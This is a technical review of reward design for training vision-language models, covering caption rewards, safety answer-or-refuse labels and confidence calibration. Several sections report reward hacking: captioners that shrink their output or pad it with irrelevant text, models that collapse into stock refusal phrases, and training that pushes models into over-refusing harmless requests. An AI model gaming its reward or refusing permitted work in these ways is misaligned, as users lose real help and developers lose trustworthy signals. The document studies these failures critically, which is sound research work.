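The two judges failed in opposite ways. UnifiedReward, a trained reward model, gave higher scores to short captions, and the captioner's output shrank until it wrote only ":description". Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave higher scores to long captions, so the captioner padded its captions with passages that had little to do with the image.

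The comparison gives CapRL an advantage, because the test is nearly identical to the training reward and even uses a fine-tuned version of the same text-only model. But the captions were evidently useful beyond this test, since they also helped in a more independent experiment. Xing and colleagues trained new vision-language models on captions, then had the models answer questions from the images themselves. With the same images, models trained on CapRL's captions averaged 59.9 over twelve benchmarks, compared with 57.1 for captions from an existing dataset, DenseFusion, and 55.5 when this training stage was skipped.

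Training needed surprisingly few questions. With 20,000 images, one question per image raised the average on five benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0, and two or three questions per image raised it to 48.5. The average was 47.3 when each reward was computed from one sampled question, 48.4 with four, and 48.3 with eight.

One question per image is enough because the captioner never sees the question and so has to describe everything that such questions usually cover. The kinds of question that the question writer tends to ask therefore matter more than the particular question attached to an image.

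### What no question asks about

The reward misses facts that question writers rarely ask about, even ones a user might want to know. In *CCCaption*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that questions from a single model miss parts of many images. They had four models write questions and kept varied sets of about ten per image. A 2B captioner trained on these questions averaged 45.9 on four benchmarks, compared with 44.1 when trained on CapRL-style questions from one model and 43.3 before training. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data, since the captioner averaged only 44.3 when trained on the varied questions with 8,000 images instead of 44,000.

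Adding more questions does less to catch things the caption invents. A model that writes questions from an image writes them about what the image contains. If the caption adds a waiter to the café, there will be no question about what he is carrying. An invented object lowers the reward only if it misleads the reader about something real, or if a question is about which of several things is absent.

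To measure the result, Tang and colleagues split captions into single statements and had a model score each statement against the image. The average score was 67.8 for untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 66.9 for CapRL's version, and scores fell on seven of nine image sets. They call this a significant increase in hallucination, but a fall of 0.9 points is small. In a training run of their own, they also saw correctness drop in the later steps while the reward kept rising.

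The small fall is more serious because the captions also became longer. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) found that CapRL roughly tripled the average length of the model's captions, from 131 to 403. If the share of false statements stays about the same, a caption three times as long contains about three times as many false statements.

Ye and colleagues print CapRL's caption for a photograph of a weathered statue with a bird on its head. A person described a stone hand reaching towards the bird from the left, but CapRL's caption describes a gloved hand that probably belongs to a gardener. The caption would still earn full reward on a question about what is on the statue's head.

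### Longer captions and a length limit

*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to video and added two terms to the reward. One is a length reward, which a caption earns in full up to 2,048 tokens and which then falls linearly to zero at 3,072. Without this term, the captioner kept adding text to cover more possible questions, until more than 30% of its responses hit the length limit and were cut off.

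The 2,048-token limit prevents unlimited growth in length, but it still allows roughly 1,500 English words, which leaves plenty of room for padding. It also applies regardless of whether the sentences are true.

The other term scores the order of timestamps. Half of it is the share of valid timestamps, meaning those where the event doesn't end before it starts, and the other half requires events to appear in chronological order. Neither half checks whether an event happened at the stated time. The multiple-choice questions test this, for example with a question about when a man first opens a door. After Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on images and then on videos, its average score on finding the time of an event from a caption rose from 10.4 to 21.4.

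They also compared the video captions with detailed reference descriptions. In the table, coverage is the share of the reference that the caption includes, and precision is the share of the caption that the judge accepts as correct.

| Test | Coverage before | Coverage after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
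| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

Coverage rose a lot, but the share of statements that the judge rejected also rose, from 11% to 18% on Dream-1K and from about 19% to 29% on CaReBench. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to true details missing from the references. Those omissions can't easily explain the whole increase, because the team had Gemini-3-Flash write denser references and relaxed the matching to accept plausible details. The relaxed matching may even have let some invented details pass.

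The image captions look better on this count. On HAT, a test of hallucination in captions, coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7 and factuality from 79.3 to 80.5. Tang and colleagues measured a slight fall in factuality for the same kind of model, so the share of false statements in image captions probably changed little.

### Separate scores for correctness, coverage and language

Penalising false statements directly has the opposite flaw. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) points out that a captioner can satisfy such a penalty by naming fewer objects. Tang and colleagues saw this happen when they rewarded only correctness: accuracy on questions about text in images, answered from the captions, fell from 50.2% to 40.5%. Rewarding both correctness and answered questions raised it to 55.3%. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) similarly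 found that when a judge gave each caption one overall score, hallucinations fell quickly, partly because the captions left out more facts.

Ye and colleagues therefore drop the multiple-choice questions and use a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, to give three scores:

- Correctness is the share of the caption's statements that are true and refer to something a person could point to in the image.
- Coverage is the share of the statements in a reference caption, written by GPT-5-mini, that the new caption includes.
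- Language is an average rating for clarity, fluency and coherence.

Without the pointing rule, the captioner filled its text with remarks that were hard to call false, such as a claim that a picture of three stones evokes calm and tranquility. Accuracy on CaptionQA, which asks questions about captions, fell to 63.5%, below the untrained model's 70.0%.

To control length, the language score counts only if the caption is between half and twice as long as the reference. With only the upper limit, captions shrank to an average length of about 80, apparently because saying less avoids mistakes. When the lower limit stayed at half but the upper limit was raised to three times the reference length, captions grew to an average of 313.

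The training program computes a separate advantage for each of the three scores, then adds the advantages, much as CORA does for correctness and consistency. If it added the scores first, it would reward an accurate but sparse caption the same as a rich but unreliable one whenever their totals matched. In the experiments, adding the scores first left the model worse than before training.

The table compares captioners based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. DCScore combines correctness and coverage, and in CapArena a judge chooses between two captions. Higher scores are better on all three tests.

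| Captioner | Length | CaptionQA | DCScore | CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 131 | 70.0 | 43.3 | −34.0 |
| CapRL | 403 | 82.6 | 48.6 | −50.6 |
| BalCapRL | 175 | 75.0 | 50.8 | −3.8 |
| BalCapRL without the language score | 375 | 76.3 | 53.4 | −51.0 |

CapRL still scores highest on the question answering it was trained for, by more than 6 points. BalCapRL produces much shorter captions that score higher on the other two tests. Without the language score, BalCapRL gives almost the same results as CapRL, with long captions that are useful for answering questions but lose to others in direct comparison. This suggests that the question reward fails to discourage bad writing. The longer captions still have a higher DCScore than the untrained model's, which shows that they are not merely filler.

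The CapArena results are less reliable than they look, because whether judges prefer CapRL's captions seems to depend on the judge or the setup. When Tang and colleagues ran the same benchmark with Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, CapRL improved on the untrained model, from −6.9 to 17.6. Even within *BalCapRL*, what appears to be the same trained model scores −12.0 in one table and −19.0 in another.

BalCapRL covers much of what the question reward misses, but it relies on a model's judgement again. Every part of its reward depends on GPT-4o-mini reading the caption correctly, and the correctness part also depends on it reading the image correctly. At the 3B size, the results on the three tests changed little with stronger judges. *VCap* (2026) similarly uses a fixed model to compare the caption with the image and give scores from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality.

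### Picking from a line-up

Zhang and colleagues, who found many wrong answer keys in questions about line charts, avoid writing questions. In LineupRL, a text-only model reads a caption of a chart and must pick the matching data series from four candidates, printed as numbers. The model answers four times, with the true series in a different position each time, and the reward is proportional to the share of correct picks. Any detail that separates the true series from the other three can raise the reward, so nobody has to decide in advance what to ask.

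The quality of the reward depends on the three wrong candidates. When Zhang and colleagues made them by shuffling, reversing or splicing the true series, the text-only model picked correctly 72.5% of the time without reading any caption. They switched to real series with a mean, spread, minimum and maximum similar to those of the true one. A false detail in a caption still doesn't lower the reward unless it points the model towards a wrong candidate.

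### Finding a planted error

*ViCrit* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the task by giving the model an image and a caption with one false phrase, which the model has to quote. The captions come from PixMo-Cap, a collection of detailed human descriptions with an average length of 196 words. GPT-4 changed one phrase in each, for example by swapping an object for a similar one or altering a colour, a count or a position. This produced 875,000 image-caption pairs.

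The checker compares the quoted words with the planted phrase. A match earns a reward of 0.9, and the right format earns another 0.1. The model may include some words on either side of the phrase, but the number of extra words needs a limit, because otherwise the model could earn the full reward by copying the whole caption.

This addresses part of what CapRL misses. The planted error can be almost anywhere in the caption, so the model has to compare every phrase with the image. A random guess is also rarely right, because a caption of that length contains dozens of phrases. The model could still find some errors from the wording alone if GPT-4's replacements fit the rest of the text poorly. A training run with blank images would show whether this happens.

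Training on this task improved Qwen2.5-VL-72B on very different tests. Accuracy rose from 35.2% to 40.1% on MathVision, from 61.3% to 65.8% on VLMsAreBlind (a test of simple visual perception), and from 45.5% to 49.4% on CharXiv (a test of reading scientific charts). These gains are measured against the model before training, so some of them could come from reinforcement learning in general.

Wang and colleagues argue that the task is as hard as writing a perfect caption, because a model that can find any error must perceive the whole scene. But the model only has to check what someone else has written, so it never has to notice that a caption leaves something out. They also suggest that a flawless critic could improve captions by repeatedly proposing changes, but it would still have to propose the missing detail itself.

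The answer keys are also imperfect. PixMo-Cap contains annotation errors, which for their 607-question benchmark Wang and colleagues corrected using OpenAI's o3 and human reviewers. If a training caption contains an uncorrected mistake, a model that picks that mistake instead of the planted one earns no reward.

### Turning preferences into two-option questions

Many writing tasks have no facts to check. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a text-only study from Baidu, built questions for such tasks from about 20,000 examples in existing preference datasets. Each example has a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or model preferred. The model being trained sees the prompt and both responses in random order, reasons about them, and answers A or B, and a program checks the letter.

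The checker can compare the model's answer with the key exactly, but the key here records a preference. A match means only that the model agrees with whoever labelled the pair, whereas in ViCrit the right answer follows from how the question was made, because GPT-4 planted the error. If a quarter of the preference labels differ from what users would choose, J is 0.5, as for any set of two-option questions with a quarter of the keys wrong. If the labellers tended to prefer long or flattering responses, training rewards the model for the same preference, and the checker can't detect this.

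The conversion removes one route to reward hacking. Both responses are fixed, so the model can't learn to write whatever a reward model overrates. But the reward never scores the model's own writing, which can improve only if learning to judge other responses also helps it write.

When Zhang and colleagues trained only on these questions, the model's responses became very short, so they added ordinary preference training, in which a reward model scores responses. This training used about 5% as many prompts and had a weight of 0.1. The table shows averages over seven tests of conversation, creative writing and instruction following.

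| Model | Untrained | Reward model only | Two-option questions plus some reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 |

The first two models, which had already learned to reason at length before answering, gained more than the third. For the Qwen reasoning model, nearly three quarters of the 3.29-point advantage over the reward model comes from two of the seven tests, AlpacaEval 2.0 and a creative-writing benchmark. When both methods used the same prompts, the advantage was 1.75 points.

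Zhang and colleagues also trained that model on the preferred and rejected responses with DPO, which makes the preferred response more likely without reinforcement learning. The model reached only 33.77, so the preference data alone do not explain the gain. However, the DPO run lacked the added reward-model training. A run with only that small component would show how much the two-option questions contributed.

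## Safety questions: answer or refuse?

A program can also check whether a model answered or refused a request labelled safe or unsafe. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with rewards based on such labels and measured how far a rising reward can diverge from good behaviour.

The researchers collected image requests from four public safety benchmarks and had a large model, Qwen3.5-397B, rate the risk of each. Requests with no risk became the benign group, high-risk requests the risky group, and everything in between the ambiguous group. The same model wrote a reference response for each request, giving normal answers to benign requests, short refusals to risky ones, and answers with a brief safety note to ambiguous ones. The main training set held 415 benign and 234 risky requests, and a second set added 260 ambiguous ones.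 Four Qwen3-VL models, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the reference responses and were then trained with GRPO, using groups of eight sampled responses per request.

### What each reward pays for

Yao and colleagues' outcome-only reward uses the risk label and a search for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" or "unable to". It ignores the image and the reference response. The answer-aware reward changes the scores for refusing and answering, and adds credit for matching the reference. The table gives these scores after weighting.

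| Request | Outcome-only, refuse | Outcome-only, answer | Answer-aware, refuse | Answer-aware, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +1.0 | −1.25 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 | −0.75 | +0.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.25 |

When the label is clear, the outcome-only reward favours the right decision, but it is still a poor proxy for a good response. Refusing a risky request scores 6 points more than answering it, while refusing a benign one scores only 3 points less, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of risk is above one in three. Risky requests make up 36% of the main training set, so a model that couldn't tell them from benign ones would score highest by refusing everything. On ambiguous requests, refusing always scores higher than answering.

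The outcome-only reward also scores the form of a response, not its substance. A response that apologises and then gives dangerous instructions would count as a refusal and earn +3 on a risky request. Each word subtracts 0.01 from the reward, and a response longer than five words gains 0.1. If all eight responses answer a benign request, their rewards therefore differ mainly by length. A careful 150-word answer earns 0.1 and an empty 20-word one earns 1.4, so GRPO pushes the model towards the empty one.

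The answer-aware reward adds a term for word overlap:

keyword score = 3 × √(share of the reference's words that appear in the response)

Covering a quarter of the words earns 1.5 points, enough to outweigh the penalty for a longer answer. The revised refusal scores alone make little difference on requests with clear labels, because the chance of risk above which refusing earns a higher score than answering moves only from 33% to 36%. Any improvement on those requests probably comes from the reference text.

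### Less hacking, but not none

To measure reward hacking, Yao and colleagues used another model, Qwen3-VL-235B, as a judge. They gave it the image, the request, the risk label, the reference and the trained model's response. The judge counted a response as hacking if, for example, it refused needlessly, ignored the request or collapsed into a stock phrase. Correct refusals did not count. The table gives the percentage of hacking responses on 320 benign and risky test requests. The evidence-aware reward adds a check of visual details to the answer-aware reward.

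| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4B | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8B | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32B | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Matching the reference answers lowered hacking at every model size, from 42.6% to 25.5% at 2B and from 18.3% to 11.9% at 32B. The 6.4-point drop at 32B has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so it is probably real too.

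Larger models hacked less under every reward, but using a larger model did not fix the outcome-only reward. The judge also scored each response from 0 to 10 against the same model's response before reinforcement learning. At 32B, 54.9% of responses got worse with the outcome-only reward, and the average score fell by 0.64 points. With the answer-aware reward, 26.4% got worse and the average rose by 0.22. At 8B, the answer-aware reward raised the average by only 0.01, so it mainly kept responses from getting worse.

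Yao and colleagues used an extreme reward that shows how far a model will follow a bad signal. It gave +5 for one exact refusal sentence and −1 for most other responses, whatever the request. After training with GRPO, 48% to 53% of responses counted as reward hacking, compared with 67% to 68% for RLOO. With DAPO, the rate fell from 67% for the 2B model to 46% for the 8B model. GRPO was also the slowest to reach a high reward on the 2B model, so it may have hacked less partly because it learned more slowly.

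All of these figures depend on one judge that isn't very independent. The judge, the trained models and the model that wrote the references all belong to the Qwen family. The judge also uses the same reference as the answer-aware reward, so a model could score well by imitating the reference's wording without becoming more useful. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased and report no comparison with human raters. The large drop at 2B would probably appear with a different judge too, but I would trust the smaller differences less.

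### Newly rewarded failures

A model may already have been refusing too much before reinforcement learning, in which case the hacking rate says little about what the training did. Yao and colleagues therefore compute a second rate, the newly rewarded failure rate, using only the requests on which the trained model earns a higher reward than it did before:

newly rewarded failure rate = share of hacking responses among those whose reward rose

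Suppose the reward rose on 60 of 100 requests, and that 30 of those 60 responses are hacking, as are 10 of the other 40. The overall hacking rate is 40%, and the newly rewarded failure rate is 50%. Failures are more common where the reward rose, which suggests that the reward and the judge measure response quality differently. A developer who tracked only the reward would see steady progress and miss this problem.

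Yao and colleagues found this pattern at 2B and 32B with both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward, though the gap between the two rates was narrower with the answer-aware reward. They conclude that training creates failures. The measure doesn't quite establish that, because it compares the rewards of the old and new responses but the judge assesses only the new one. If a model used to refuse a benign request in thirty words and now refuses it in ten, its reward rises by 0.2 and the refusal counts as newly rewarded, even though the model also refused before. To count new failures, the judge would have to assess the old response too. The before-and-after scores come closer to showing real harm.

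### Ambiguous requests

Adding ambiguous requests raised the hacking rate in every comparison that Yao and colleagues report. With the outcome-only reward, the rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% for the 2B model and from 33.2% to 39.3% for the 4B model. With the answer-aware reward, it rose by 3.3 to 5.1 percentage points across the four model sizes.

They blame the increase in hacking on the reward's bias towards refusal, not on the difficulty of the requests. The answer-aware results make this doubtful. The answer-aware reward favours answering ambiguous requests, yet hacking at 2B still rose by 5.1 points, almost as much as the 5.5 points with the outcome-only reward. The ambiguous requests went into both the training set and the test set, so a harder test could explain some of the increase. Testing models trained with and without the ambiguous requests on the same test set would separate the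 effect of training from the effect of a harder test.

The labels are also a problem because the reference for an ambiguous request is always an answer with a safety note, so the judge will tend to mark a refusal as hacking. The outcome-only reward favors refusing the same request. The two standards conflict by design, and neither establishes what a careful person would do with a particular request.

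### Checking the visual evidence

The evidence-aware reward was meant to stop models from describing things that an image doesn't show. For each training image, Qwen3.5-397B listed about 19 visible objects, people and actions. A response earns up to 0.75 points for naming them and loses up to 1.6 points for content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference.

Hacking was 2.2 to 3.4 points higher than with the answer-aware reward at all four sizes. Each difference has a standard error of roughly 3 points, so none is convincing alone, but all four are in the same direction. Yao and colleagues suggest that models learned to mention objects just to earn credit. The penalty may also do harm, since a response that says "vehicle" when the list says "car" loses points as if it had invented an object.

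In a separate experiment on questions about charts, Qwen3-VL-235B judged whether each response's claims fitted the image, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The two experiments differed in task as well as in type of check, although Yao and colleagues say that only the check differed. The same model also judged the evidence during training and measured hacking afterwards. A model that sees the image plausibly checks evidence better than a word list does, but this comparison is weak support for that idea. A fair test would run both checks on the safety requests and use a different model to measure hacking afterwards.

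### Over-refusal with a balanced reward

Refusing harmless requests, or over-refusal, is a familiar side effect of safety training. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), a dataset of safety preferences, reports that training on safety preferences can make a model refuse harmless requests more often than the original model did.

A checkable label need not have this effect. In *SafeGRPO*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 score the safety of about 3,000 images, their accompanying texts and the two combined, from 0 to 10. They kept only pairs with high-confidence scores of 3 or less, or 7 or more. The model being trained has to label all three before it responds. Half of the reward is for the labels. The other half is for refusing unsafe combinations and answering safe ones, and the model gets it only if it also labels the combination correctly.

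A correct refusal and a correct answer get the same reward here, so refusing has the higher expected reward only when a request is, by the model's estimate, more likely unsafe than safe. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. Jailbreak tests use prompts designed to trick a model into helping with something harmful, and MOSSBench contains harmless requests that look sensitive.

| Training | Safety score on jailbreak tests | Refusals on MOSSBench |
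|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 27.0% |
| Imitation, VLGuard data | 96.9 | 98.3% |
| Imitation, Think-in-Safety data | 97.9 | 68.7% |
| *SafeGRPO* | 99.2 | 24.3% |

MOSSBench has 300 requests, so the fall from 27.0% to 24.3% is a difference of eight requests. That is too few to show that over-refusal declined, though it clearly did not rise. The imitation baselines are less informative than they look, because the VLGuard run also severely damaged the model's general abilities, cutting its score on school science questions from 86% to 7%.

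Rong and colleagues discarded the middle scores, which also excluded the requests on which Yao and colleagues' models did worst. They too detect refusals by keywords, including "sorry" and "unsafe". Someone who asks whether a frayed cable is dangerous should be told that it is unsafe, but the checker would mark that answer as a refusal.

### What a correct label leaves out

Even when an answer-or-refuse label is correct, it gives a curt "I can't help with that" the same reward as a refusal that explains the danger and suggests a safe alternative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) treats the wording of refusals as a separate goal, keeping the decision to refuse while steering the response towards explanations and alternatives.

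A label that says only "answer" or "refuse" also can't represent partial help. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a technical question about igniting a compound used in fireworks. The person asking might run licensed displays or want to build a weapon. OpenAI's o3, trained to comply or refuse, fully answered one wording of the question and refused a more suspicious wording that asked for the same information. It decided based on the apparent intent, although the danger lay in the details of the answer.

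Yuan and colleagues instead score the response itself for helpfulness and safety, each from 0 to 1, and multiply:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose that full instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general safety advice with a referral to a licensed professional scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, respectively. If the label is "refuse", a checker that classifies the safety advice as an answer would mark it wrong.

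Human raters compared responses from two text-only models that differed only in this part of their training. They judged 90% of responses safe with the new reward and 87% with refusal training. They found the response from the model trained with the new reward more helpful in 53% of comparisons, and the other model's response more helpful in 30%. This is good evidence that the label left out something people value. However, the new reward comes from trained models, so developers who use it give up the checkable answer. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) also warns against assuming that a high-level answer is harmless.

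Whether a request is safe can also depend on context outside the labelled request. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) contains three-turn conversations about an image in which each message is harmless by itself and the harmful intent is clear only when the three are read together. An answer key that labels each message separately would mark all three safe.

When a question includes an image, people may disagree about the right response. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested 18 models by asking them to describe pictures of written requests for something harmful. The preferred response described the picture and gave a warning, but left out the harmful text. The best model, GPT-5-Nano, did this 12.9% of the time. GPT-5 simply answered 97% of the time, while GPT-4.1 refused 70% of the time. But the user can already read the text in the picture, so it is debatable whether repeating it does any harm.

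### Captions that carry the risk

In *SafeCap*, by contrast, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) do not count a caption as harmful for repeating such text. Their method trains a model to describe the image first, so that any danger in it is written down before the model responds. It adapts CapRL's caption rewards to safety, with separate rewards for the caption, the answer and the format.

For the caption reward, a text-only model, Qwen3-4B, reads the caption and responds to the user's question. A judge checks whether Qwen3-4B's response and the trained model's response agree about safety. If they do, the caption gets a score from 0 to 5 for its level of detail, and otherwise it gets nothing. The check doesn't use a safety label, so two refusals of a harmless request also count as agreeing. The judge doesn't see the image, so invented details can raise the score.

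The answer reward keeps helpfulness in view through what Ma and colleagues call retention, a score u from 0 to 5 for how well the answer meets the legitimate need behind the question. A second score h, also from 0 to 5, measures risk:

answer reward = u × 0.35^h

A complete, safe answer earns a reward of 5. One point of risk cuts that to 1.75, which is less than the 2 earned by a safe but shallow answer with a retention of 2. A refusal that doesn't engage with the question has a retention of 0 and earns nothing, while a fully harmful answer with a retention of 5 and a risk of 5 earns 0.03. If seven of eight responses were refusals like this and the other was fully harmful, GRPO would give the harmful response an advantage of +2.65 on this part of the reward. That case is probably rare, since a refusal that gives even a little useful information earns 1.

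The table gives average scores on five safety tests and six general vision tests. "Base" marks models that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

| Model | Safety, untrained, no caption | Safety, untrained, caption first | Safety, SafeCap | Vision, untrained, no caption | Vision, SafeCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 51.2 | 42.0 | 46.0 | 48.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B-Base | 35.0 | 41.7 | 45.4 | 46.2 | 46.1 |
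| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.0 | 50.4 | 57.1 | 56.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 38.3 | 40.4 | 59.4 | 53.3 | 53.1 |

Ma and colleagues report that SafeCap training raised safety scores by 3.7 to 19.0 points, compared with untrained models that also had to write a caption first. Writing a caption had made the two instruction-tuned models less safe, and SafeCap only recovered some or all of that loss. The 2B model was safer before training, when it answered without a caption, than it was after training. The base models became safer than their untrained versions, with or without captions, and vision scores held steady.

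The captions seem to have contributed less to safety than the answer reward. Removing the caption reward lowered the safety score by 2.5 points, while removing the answer reward lowered it by 6.5. The caption reward was meant to help a model that sees only the captions respond safely. But when Qwen3-4B answered from captions alone, its safety score was lower with the trained model's captions (39.6) than with the untrained 4B-Base model's (42.8).

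Steady vision scores are also weak evidence that a model doesn't over-refuse. The trained model refused fewer than 1% of questions on two of the general vision tests, but those questions don't look dangerous. Of the five safety tests, only MSSBench also counts refusals of safe requests as errors. After training, the four models' MSSBench scores changed by +0.5, +3.3, −0.9 and −3.6 points. The largest fall was for 4B-Base, which had the largest overall gain in safety.

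## Uncertainty and the errors people fail to notice

Ordinary questions reward a model more for guessing than for admitting it can't tell. Their answer key has no entry for "I don't know", so that response scores 0, while a blind guess among four options scores 0.25 on average. An answer key for safety requests, by contrast, can list refusal as the right response.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if every response earns 1 or 0 and abstaining always earns 0, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the question. Their argument concerns text-only models, and mostly the tests that developers use to compare them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know".

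The same incentive operates in GRPO. Suppose a model answers a question about a blurred sign eight times. It abstains four times with "I can't tell" and guesses four times, and one guess is right. The correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65. The abstentions and the wrong guesses each get −0.38, so training makes abstaining less likely.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some exams do. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, a model that is right with probability p earns p − c(1 − p) on average by answering. Answering therefore pays only if

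p > c ÷ (1 + c)

The table shows this threshold for several penalties, along with the average reward for a blind guess.

| Penalty c | Confidence needed to answer | Blind guess, yes/no | Blind guess, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| 1/3 | 25% | +0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.00 | −2.00 |

A penalty of 1/3 for a wrong answer reduces the expected reward of blind guessing among four options to zero, but guessing on a yes/no question still has a positive expected reward. A model that can rule out one of the four options also gains by guessing, since it is right a third of the time. A dataset that mixes both kinds of question needs a penalty above 1, or a separate penalty for each kind, to discourage guessing.

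With a penalty of 1, the eight responses about the blurred sign have an average reward of −0.25. The abstentions now get an advantage of +0.38, the wrong guesses −1.13 and the lucky guess +1.89. Training makes abstaining more likely, although it still reinforces the lucky guess most.

The penalty has no effect in a group where no response abstains. Rewards of 1 and −1 then produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, because GRPO's normalisation cancels the difference. A model that never says "I can't tell" would first have to learn to say it, for example by imitation. A weak model facing a high penalty may instead learn to abstain in all eight responses, after which the question provides no training signal.

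The right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake does. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't. The rule can also give credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. A credit of 0.75 sets the same threshold as a penalty of 3, and the two produce identical advantages under GRPO.

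On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) abstained more often as the stated confidence threshold rose, but not often enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, all four scored lower than a model that never answered. This test of existing models on text questions shows that they were overconfident, but not that training with a stated penalty would fix the problem.

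### Rewarding an honest confidence score

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is, which leaves the user to decide which answers to trust. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train text-only models to do this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards):

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected reward is 2pq − q². This reaches its maximum, p², when q equals p, so the model can't gain by misstating its confidence, and it still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A model that guesses blindly among four options gets an average reward of 0.06 if it reports 25% confidence and −0.5 if it reports 100%.

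Some formulas that reward honest probabilities would not work here. The logarithmic score, a common alternative, has no limit on its penalty for misplaced confidence. With it, a model that is 50% sure of its answer and reports that honestly has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model can get 0 instead by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the facts it needed. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

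| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training on correctness alone, the model's calibration error was almost exactly its share of wrong answers, both on HotpotQA (37%) and on the other tests (46%), so it must have claimed near-certainty on almost every question. RLCR nearly eliminated the error on HotpotQA, while accuracy fell by about one point. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to reason about its uncertainty lowered the error only from 37% to 34%, so most of RLCR's improvement came from its reward.

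The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions, where the error of 0.21 was still large. Damani and colleagues also found that the model could assign high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later study of language models, argues that such rewards train models toward the wrong goal. A user who can accept 5% wrong answers wants the model to answer as many questions as possible within that limit. How many it can answer depends on whether it ranks its sound answers above its doubtful ones across many questions. The method therefore uses a whole set of questions to find the confidence threshold that fits the user's chosen risk, then rewards each confidence score according to which side of the threshold it falls on.

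### Confidence about what an image shows

A vision-language model can be wrong because it misread the image or because it reasoned badly from a correct reading. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) has the model state separate confidence scores for its reading of the image and its reasoning. It combines them with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower score. A model that states 20% confidence in its reading and 100% in its reasoning gets a combined confidence of 33%, while an ordinary average would give 60%.

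The combined score gets an RLCR-style reward based on the answer key. The visual score needs its own target, because no key records whether the model described the image correctly. The training program estimates this target by measuring how much the model's predictions for its description change when 80% of the image is hidden, and how certain those predictions are when the whole image is visible. The target is high if the predictions depend strongly on the image and the model is certain of them.

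Neither measurement establishes that the description is true. A model that attends closely to a beanie but labels it a beret with high confidence would get a high visual target. The estimate is useful but far from a substitute for an answer key. When Gemini 3 Pro judged 1,500 descriptions, the estimate ranked a correct description above an incorrect one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for chance.

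Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 12,000 questions from ViRL and tested it on thirteen benchmarks. They also adapted RLCR to images as a baseline.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Confidence with images | Confidence without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 0.421 | 92.6% | 69.8% |
| RLCR | 70.4% | 0.167 | 93.7% | 53.2% |
| VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.098 | 83.4% | 21.8% |

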